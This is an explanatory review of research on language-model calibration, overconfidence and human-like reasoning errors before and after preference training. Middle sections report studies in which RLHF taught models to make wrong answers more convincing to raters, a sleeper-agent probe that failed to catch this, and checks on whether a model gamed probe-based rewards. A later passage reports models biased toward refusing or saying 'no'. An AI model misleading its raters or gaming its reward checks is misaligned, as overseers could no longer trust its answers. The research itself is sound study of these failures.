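A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of the mismatch. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90 percent confidence and ten with 60 percent, and gets six right in each group. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the ECE is 15 points.

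*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two public models before and after preference training. Each model rated its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale. This shift occurred with both reinforcement learning and DPO.

To test whether the reward could explain the change, the researchers took pairs of better and worse answers and added a confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer the high one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without confidence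 scores.

This is direct evidence that the reward models give higher scores to confident answers, but it doesn't show exactly where that bias came from. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps raters' dislike of hedging.

They tried two corrections. The first was to fine-tune the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. On a school mathematics test, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.44 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The second left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores during training:

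r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the answer's score without its confidence line, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0 and an answer scores 0.6. Stating 90 percent confidence lowers its reward to 0.28, while stating 10 percent raises it to 0.92. For an answer that scores 1.4, stating 90 percent confidence raises the reward to 1.72, and stating 10 percent lowers it to 1.08.

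Both corrections can be applied without knowing the right answer, which makes them easy to use. But both treat the approval of raters or of the reward model as a substitute for correctness, so if a persuasive mistake has won that approval, they teach the model to be more confident about it.

### Calibration in 2026

Reward models still penalise expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a major leaderboard, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A sound reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer was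 the hedged one.

Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models by ablating one direction, the mean difference between the last-layer activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The models still scored direct answers higher where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but they now scored hedged answers higher where that ranking had been wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent.

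The same kind of intervention failed on sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. Hedging may be easier to isolate because it shows up in a few stock phrases, while agreeing with a mistaken user looks much like agreeing with a correct one.

A second test was less encouraging. Each answer carried a label of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the rank correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. They then removed the directions associated with the labels, varying the strength of the removal. The table gives the correlation for three of the five models, with 0 meaning no relationship.

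| Reward model | Unchanged | Half removed | Fully removed | Removed 1.5 times over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in one model and eliminated most of it in the other two. The directions evidently contained some information about correctness as well as the bias, in proportions that varied by model. To choose how much to remove, a developer would need a set of answers known to be right or wrong. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much better calibrated an assistant would become.

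Language models are still overconfident, and raters are not the only cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they raise accuracy. It also attributes overconfidence to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), models already had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on mathematics problems, and training with verifiable rewards, which involved no raters, made them even more overconfident. However, according to *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training for reasoning can make stated confidence more accurate as a by-product, because models that check their work and backtrack tend to judge their chances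 of being right better.

Adding calibration to the reward is harder than it looks. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes the term

−|p − c|

where p is the model's confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This term would actually encourage overconfidence. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, reporting 0.7 earns an average of −(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), or −0.42, but reporting 1.0 earns −0.30. The squared version, −(p − c)², doesn't have this flaw, since it gives −0.21 for reporting 0.7 and −0.30 for reporting 1.0. Both versions need to know whether the answer is correct, and the paper acknowledges that this is usually unknown for open-ended questions.

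*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that combining even a sound calibration term with an ordinary preference reward gives a model an incentive to look calibrated instead of being calibrated. Earlier work had found that stated confidence bunches around a few values even after training meant to improve it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem and reports that an extra round of fine-tuning before that training reduced the bunching. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses preference training itself to improve calibration. It builds pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence, marks the better-calibrated one as preferred, and trains on them with DPO. Because the claims are identical, the model can't learn to prefer one answer for its content.

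### Wrong answers that people accept

Confidence is only one way to convince a rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether RLHF makes whole arguments and programs more correct or only more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which included running it on their own tests if they wished. Each task used 250 questions. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a model had gone through RLHF.

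The models had about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model built for that task and another against a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest of the available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average.

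| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' judgments that were wrong (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance.

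The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Their comments suggest that the trained reading model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, while the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Student raters who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

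When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

#### The failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reading experiment was much less realistic than it had seemed. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could only score an argument on how plausible it sounded. The language model was given only the first few hundred tokens of the passage during training. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. Without that information, the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its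 reward only by learning to persuade.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed around 50 percent. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the other changes, accuracy again stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, so the original result also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

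The programming experiment had milder flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment or the version with the task-specific reward, and they did not repeat any of the human judgments.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is a fair description of many raters, but it is a better reason to withhold the passage from the reward model than from the model that has to answer. Their paper had also presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

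The original study is therefore good evidence for the narrower claim that training makes wrong answers more convincing when neither the reward nor the model has access to the facts. It is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, where being right usually helps earn the reward. The replication's trained model still got 28 percent of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people find those answers more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

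#### A probe that missed the effect

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's activations. They adapted a probe that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. They derived the probe's direction from two short exchanges in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. On the sleeper agent, the probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen good one, was 99.3 percent. On the models trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and so did a small trained network that the researchers used in its place, even after they tried many settings.

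The activations may still have contained some sign of the errors. The sleeper agent had learned to behave badly on cue, which may well leave a distinctive trace. A model that has drifted towards whatever raters accept may have no such trace to detect. If it never saw the facts, it may not represent its answer as wrong. A probe trained on examples of true and false claims targets a different signal and could succeed where this one failed.

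### Answers that seem to fit the reader

People are also poor judges of statements about themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then handed them all the same text, presented as their individual results. It contained vague sentences that would suit almost anyone, but on average the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Forer effect.

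Some critics of language models have argued since 2023 that preference training favours statements that seem specific to the reader but are really generic. In their account, raters often lack specialist knowledge and time, so they rank answers mainly by tone and structure. The reward model can't check facts either and learns to reward whatever sounds accurate. The language model then learns to produce these generic statements, much as a fortune teller learns which remarks impress clients. The reader supplies the missing meaning and credits the model with insight.

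The first part of this argument is close to what Zhou and colleagues and Leng and colleagues measured. The step from a convincing tone to vague statements is a separate claim, made without measurements. Some critics go further and conclude that the apparent intelligence of these models is an illusion, created by people reading meaning into vague text. That can't explain correct answers to problems that a program checks, since the check doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation.

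More recent studies confirm that people are susceptible. Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs*, showed 238 participants chatbot predictions that were fictitious and written in advance. Participants rated positive predictions 36 percent more valid than negative ones, 42 percent more personalised, 27 percent more reliable and 22 percent more useful. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites a study of 3,075 people in which a majority came to prefer sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. These results describe readers and don't show that training has made models exploit the weakness. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also varied how pleasant the predictions were, not how vague.

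*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence about training. In its experiment, models rated the profundity of sentences that sound deep but mean nothing, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave these sentences an average of 2.56 and GPT-4 gave them 3.70. A version of Llama 2 with RLHF consistently gave higher ratings than one without it. But its ratings were higher for every kind of sentence, including mundane ones, so RLHF may simply have made its ratings more generous overall. The experiment also measures only how models rate sentences, not what they write.

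None of these studies tests the argument directly. That would require training two models from the same starting point, one on ordinary preference data and one on comparisons by raters who had checked for vagueness, then counting the generic statements each makes about its users. There is some reason to doubt the argument, because people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study often disagreed with reward models that favoured vague answers. But those answers explained general topics, and readers may be less critical of vague remarks about their own character.

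### Using the model's activations as the reward

If raters can't tell a made-up claim from a true one when both are stated confidently, a developer could look for the difference inside the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tried this on hallucinations. They trained the open model Gemma 3 12B with rewards that came largely from probes on its activations.

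1. Gemma wrote long answers to about 20,000 questions that call for many facts, in fields such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. Of about five million claims, it found support for 65 percent, labelled 23 percent unsupported and could not settle the rest.
2. One probe learned to find the claims in Gemma's text from its activations. A second learned to estimate the probability that a claim was unsupported.
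3. Gemma then tried to repair its unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Two more probes learned to predict these grades, one for corrections and the other for retractions, in which the model only withdraws a claim.
4. During training, whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, correct or retract it. The reward multiplied the relevant probe's score by Gemma's own ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic.

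In one example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then stopped to check and changed the number to seven. Using probes instead of Gemini for the rewards cut the cost of the first 300 training steps from an estimated $344,000 to about $3,800.

#### How much of the improvement comes from training

Hallucinations fell by 58 percent on 999 test questions, but only when the probes were running and the model wrote 32 versions of each repair. The table shows how much each contributed.

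| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Original model, probes on, repairs inserted into the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model, probes on, repairs kept separate | 31% |
| Trained model, probes on, repairs inserted | slightly under 58% |
| The same, with the best of 32 repairs | 58% |

Someone who downloaded the trained model and used it normally would see only the 10 percent reduction. Another 35 points came from placing repairs in the middle of an answer, which made what the model wrote next more accurate. Much of that gain needed no training: Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, reports that the original model achieved a 24.9 percent reduction this way. The remaining 13 points came from the repaired claims themselves. Choosing among 32 repairs added little after training.

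Using probes to select repairs mattered more in another test. The original model wrote 256 repairs for each hallucination, and either the probes or Gemma itself chose the best. The repairs chosen by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma chose by grading them in words. Prasad and colleagues take this to mean that the activations contain a judgment that Gemma can't output when prompted. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma wasn't.

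#### Whether the model gamed the probes

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. As with Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, the trained model could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by shifting its own activations.

The researchers checked in several ways whether the model had learned wording that fooled the probes. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9 percent of the time. Most scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, although one general-knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which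 suggests training had left the relevant features intact.

The final count of hallucinations came from Gemini's web searches rather than the probes, so the reduction is more than a higher probe score. But Gemini also produced the probes' training labels, so a mistake it makes consistently would go unnoticed in both training and evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this problem. They also say that a model might still learn to evade the probes if trained for longer than the 360 steps they used. Rewards built from SAE features have failed in other settings.

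#### When the signal is wrong

Ordinary preference training relies on a rater's impression of the text. The probes instead read the model's activations, which may differ between an invention and a fact even when the wording doesn't. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use this difference on its own. It may not reliably identify whether a task calls for facts or fiction, its earlier training may have rewarded fluent invention, or the parts of the model that check facts may have little influence on the parts that write. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show that preference training caused the hallucinations.

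The probe estimates whether Gemini would reject a claim, not whether the model itself doubts it. The estimate should be most accurate where the model has some trace of uncertainty. A model that had learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia would probably have none. The same goes for facts that have changed since developers collected the text. In these cases the probe would probably approve a false claim, and training on its scores would reinforce the error.

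The probes may also make the opposite mistake and flag a true claim when the model is unsure about a real but obscure book or court case. In the tests, about 15 percent of the alarms were false. The probes also missed 44 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to correct 42 percent of those they caught.

The method also covers only part of the error that Wen and colleagues described, because it checks individual claims such as names, dates and numbers. Some of the misleading arguments in their study relied on selective quotation or a subtle mistake about cause and effect. Such an argument can persuade a rater of a false conclusion even if every individual claim in it is true.

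## Decoy, certainty and belief errors before and after fine-tuning

Raters have an obvious reason to reward agreement, polish and confidence, but not inconsistent choices between two gambles, and they probably see few answers about gambles. If a model makes this kind of error more often after fine-tuning (any training that follows pretraining), raters' tastes may not be the cause. The model may have learned the error from example answers, or fine-tuning may have brought out a tendency learned in pretraining.

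Much of the evidence concerns three errors that psychologists first studied in people:

- The decoy effect is a switch from one option to another when a third, clearly inferior option appears. A shopper prefers a $130 phone rated 40 to a $350 phone rated 60, but switches to the $350 phone after seeing one that costs $440 and is rated 50.
- The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to an outcome because it is certain. Someone prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but takes the $3,000 when the chances are 80 and 100 percent.
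- Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" sounds valid because the conclusion is true, but the premises would also hold if all the transparent gems were other stones.

In the certainty example, the error is switching from the $4,000 in the first choice to the safe $3,000 in the second. A cautious person can reasonably choose the $3,000 both times. Both chances in the second choice are four times those in the first. If u is the value a person places on a sum of money, 0.2 · u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 · u(3,000) exactly when 0.8 · u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000), so no consistent set of values explains switching.

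### Scores before and after fine-tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) turned the classic experiments into about 7,800 prompts. Each experiment had a control version and a treatment version, which added whatever triggers the error in people, such as the decoy. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chose a target option, minus the share of control prompts on which it did. If a model takes the $3,000 in 90 percent of treatment prompts and 70 percent of control prompts, its score is 0.20. A positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people.

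For belief bias, the control arguments used made-up words, as in "All zint are thade", and the target was the correct answer. One score covers valid arguments with believable conclusions, and the other covers invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. Believability points to the right answer in both cases, so a positive score means the model did better when it could rely on believability.

The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning. The GPT-3 column has three values, for the pretrained model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained with RLHF.

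| Bias score | Mistral 7B → Mistral Instruct | T5 → Flan-T5 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, target is the expensive option | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.02 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.13 → −0.02 |
| Decoy, target is the cheaper option | −0.05 → −0.03 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.17 → −0.08 → 0.08 |
| Certainty effect | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.01 → 0.26 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 |
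| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 |

Scores for the certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three families, although T5's rise on the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results are irregular, partly because some models favored certain options for other reasons. The pretrained GPT-3 almost always chose whichever option came last. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make that choice more common.

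Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had instruction tuning but no preference training, so these errors can grow without rewards from raters. Flan-T5 probably didn't pick them up indirectly from an older chatbot either, because its training data, Flan, is a collection of more than 1,000 language-processing tasks.

Only the last step in the GPT-3 column involves RLHF. In that step, the certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67, while the belief scores changed much less. Shah and colleagues suspect that raters have biases including risk aversion, which could explain the stronger preference for certain outcomes. But OpenAI has not published exactly how the two versions differ, and Itzhak and colleagues had no access to the raters' comparisons used in training. They also tested GPT-4, which had lower certainty and belief scores than the RLHF version of GPT-3 but a much higher score for one kind of decoy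 (0.38 compared with zero).

### What a score near zero can hide

The pretrained models mostly scored close to zero, as would a model that answers at random, so their scores don't show that fine-tuning created the errors. A model has to judge arguments reasonably well before believability can distort its judgment, and in the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the arguments and belief bias rose together.

Mistral provides the clearest sign of a hidden tendency. When the prompt began with a few unrelated example choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, the pretrained model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's score without examples. The examples did not change the model's weights, so the model must have learned the tendency during pretraining. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

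Later work on gambles also suggests that pretrained models choose less systematically than instruction-tuned ones. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) used a range of formulas from economics to predict models' choices between lotteries. The best formula predicted 70 percent of the choices of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 94 percent for its instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figure rose from 75 to 83 percent. A certainty effect is easier to detect in a model that chooses consistently. The paper also tested two models that it calls RLHF-aligned, but one specialises in mathematics and the other learned from the outputs of DeepSeek R1, so we can learn little from either about the effect of raters.

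A model can also get a positive certainty score without giving certainty any special weight. Suppose a model values money at its square root, which makes it cautious but consistent. It values the two options at 12.6 and 13.7 in the control version, and at 50.6 and 54.8 in the treatment version, so it should choose the $3,000 both times. But the gap is four times as large in the treatment version, so small influences such as the order of the options will change its choice less often. The model will therefore choose the $3,000 more often in that version, which produces a positive score. According to *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, the standard psychological account of the certainty effect, describes the choices of an instruction-tuned Gemma model well. A model that shows the human pattern may therefore do so for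 different reasons than people do.

The belief scores have a similar weakness, because a model may reason better about diamonds than about zint. Such a model would score above zero on both kinds of argument even if it ignored whether the conclusions were believable.

### Swapping the training data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines where the errors come from using two models, T5 with 11 billion parameters and OLMo with 7 billion, chosen because fine-tuning had changed them in different ways. The original developers had tuned T5 on Flan and OLMo on Tulu 2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants.

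| Bias score, pretrained → fine-tuned | OLMo | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

On valid arguments, fine-tuning moved the belief score in opposite directions. OLMo's result is odd because believable conclusions made it less likely to recognise a valid argument. The model may have answered "invalid" more often when an argument used real words. That would explain why the table shows a lower score on valid arguments and a higher one on invalid arguments, but the study doesn't test this.

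These results can't show whether the pretrained model or the tuning data was responsible, because the two models differed in both. The researchers therefore tuned each pretrained model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds to vary the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights. They measured 32 errors, 30 of them from an existing benchmark of management decisions, in each of the resulting 12 models and the two original tuned versions. If the tuning data determines the errors, models tuned on the same dataset, such as Flan, should show similar errors, whereas if pretraining determines them, models built from the same pretrained model, such as OLMo, should.

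The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and compared the two ways of grouping the points. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all the models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means almost no grouping. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had fully fine-tuned showed the same order, with 0.096 for the pretrained model and 0.014 for the tuning data.

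The pretrained model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 indicates only weak grouping. The average distance between two models was 1.18 if they shared a pretrained model and 1.33 if they did not, a difference of only about 11 percent. Individual errors also varied a great deal, as the scores for four of them, averaged over three seeds, show. The framing effect is a change in choice when only the wording changes, and loss aversion is weighing losses more heavily than equal gains.

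| Average bias score | OLMo + Tulu 2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu 2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

For belief bias and framing, the scores depended on the pretrained model and hardly changed with the tuning data. Loss aversion showed the reverse pattern, and both models scored higher after tuning on Tulu 2. With 32 errors and only three seeds, some patterns like this could arise by chance. The certainty effect was too unstable to attribute to either the pretrained model or the tuning data. Three OLMo models trained on the same data with different seeds scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16.

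### Reconciling the two studies

*Instructed to Bias* found that fine-tuning increases these errors, while *Planted in Pretraining* concluded that they come mainly from pretraining. The findings are compatible because *Instructed to Bias* compared models before and after tuning, and the swap in *Planted in Pretraining* compared tuned models with one another. The swap can explain why tuned models differ, but not why their scores all rose. If every instruction dataset raised the certainty score by 0.3 in every model, the distances between the models would stay the same and the swap would not detect the increase.

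Both results would make sense if pretraining gives a model certain tendencies and instruction tuning makes it answer questions directly enough for those tendencies to show. Itzhak and colleagues suggest something similar when they distinguish a model's latent bias from the bias that appears in its answers. The sign of the belief score fits this account, since it stayed negative for OLMo and positive for T5 with both datasets.

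The amount or method of fine-tuning seems to affect how strong an error becomes, even if pretraining influences its direction. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments, but the researchers' own version averaged only 0.10. They tuned theirs on 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

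In this experiment, "pretraining" covers architecture and size as well as the text the models learned from. T5 and OLMo differ in all three, so swapping one for the other can't show that the text is the cause. Both models are small by current standards, and T5 dates from 2020.

### Evidence on preference training

The swap involved no comparisons between answers and no reward model, so it provides no direct evidence about rewards from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on reward models, but of values rather than reasoning errors. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings, then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about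 individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models already differed in the same way.

The gap between the reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons, and a reward model built from Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. A reward model can therefore give high scores to something its raters never preferred. This weakens one argument for blaming raters for an error, because the reward model's bias could also come from the pretrained model it was built from. Training reward models from several pretrained models on the same comparisons would help separate the two causes.

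No published study appears to have measured the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias just before and just after preference training in a current model. The closest evidence concerns moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people do. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it.

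The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version did not. Neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, so fine-tuning does not always produce these biases. Meta's chatbot tuning combined instruction tuning with preference training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The human participants did not share the bias towards "no", so raters are unlikely to have simply passed on their own bias. The raters may have preferred cautious answers, which would have a similar effect.

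*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that fine-tuning generally teaches models human errors. The researchers tested how well Qwen, Llama and OLMo models predict the individual choices of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Fine-tuned models almost always predicted these choices less well than their pretrained versions did, with the largest differences in reasoning and language tasks. If fine-tuning mainly taught models to err as people do, it should have improved the predictions. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The researchers suggest that pretrained models pick up human shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

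A less human-like model does not necessarily make fewer errors, as the bias towards "no" shows. Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six errors from the benchmark used in the swap. Only one error, a pull towards an irrelevant number, clearly ran in the human direction. Four others leaned the opposite way in every model, but there were only five questions per error, and just one of those reversals was statistically reliable. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to questions about preferences become more human-like as models get larger or more advanced. The rise in human-like errors that *Instructed to Bias* found in older models may therefore still occur for some tasks, but it is not a general rule.

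### If the error is already in the pretrained features

Researchers can test whether a tendency survives fine-tuning by moving activations between the pretrained and tuned versions of a model. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for social stereotypes in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They gave a model sentences about a social group and added noise to the words that name the group, which weakened its preference for the stereotyped version. They then replaced one disturbed activation with the original and measured how much of the preference returned. The pretrained and tuned versions each recovered about as much of the preference with the other's activations as with their own, so fine-tuning had evidently left the internal pattern largely unchanged. The three pairs of models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Stereotypes may also differ from errors in logic or choice, so the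 same test on belief bias would be more informative.

If these reasoning errors also survive in this way, correcting the raters' comparisons would not remove them, just as the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived does not reduce the original level of agreement. Yahia and colleagues recommend intervening during pretraining, as do Itzhak and colleagues, but that is expensive and comes too late for existing models.

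Changing a feature inside the finished model is more practical. A direction found in a pretrained model might also work in several of its tuned versions, so developers wouldn't have to search for it again. But the same correction may not suit a different pretrained model. For example, lowering the belief score on valid arguments would bring T5's score closer to zero but make OLMo's existing error worse.

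A feature can also exist before fine-tuning but have little influence on the answers. Sun, Jun and colleagues found this for features that indicate whether a model is addressing someone, which strongly affected sycophancy only after fine-tuning. In such a case, pretraining supplies the feature and fine-tuning makes the model use it in the wrong place. Deleting the feature could then remove something the model needs. For example, knowing that some diamonds are transparent helps a model answer questions about diamonds. Belief bias occurs when that knowledge affects its judgment of whether an argument is valid, so a good correction would reduce this influence and leave the knowledge intact.

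## Believable conclusions taken for valid arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Belief bias can lead people to reject valid arguments as well as accept invalid ones. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which sounds false. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes sounds true but doesn't follow, because both premises would still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

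Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students arguments like these in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They embedded the premises in short passages on current affairs and told the students to assume that everything in each passage was true. The table shows how many students accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Conclusions accepted (%) | Believable | Unbelievable |
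|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92 | 46 |
| Invalid argument | 92 | 8 |

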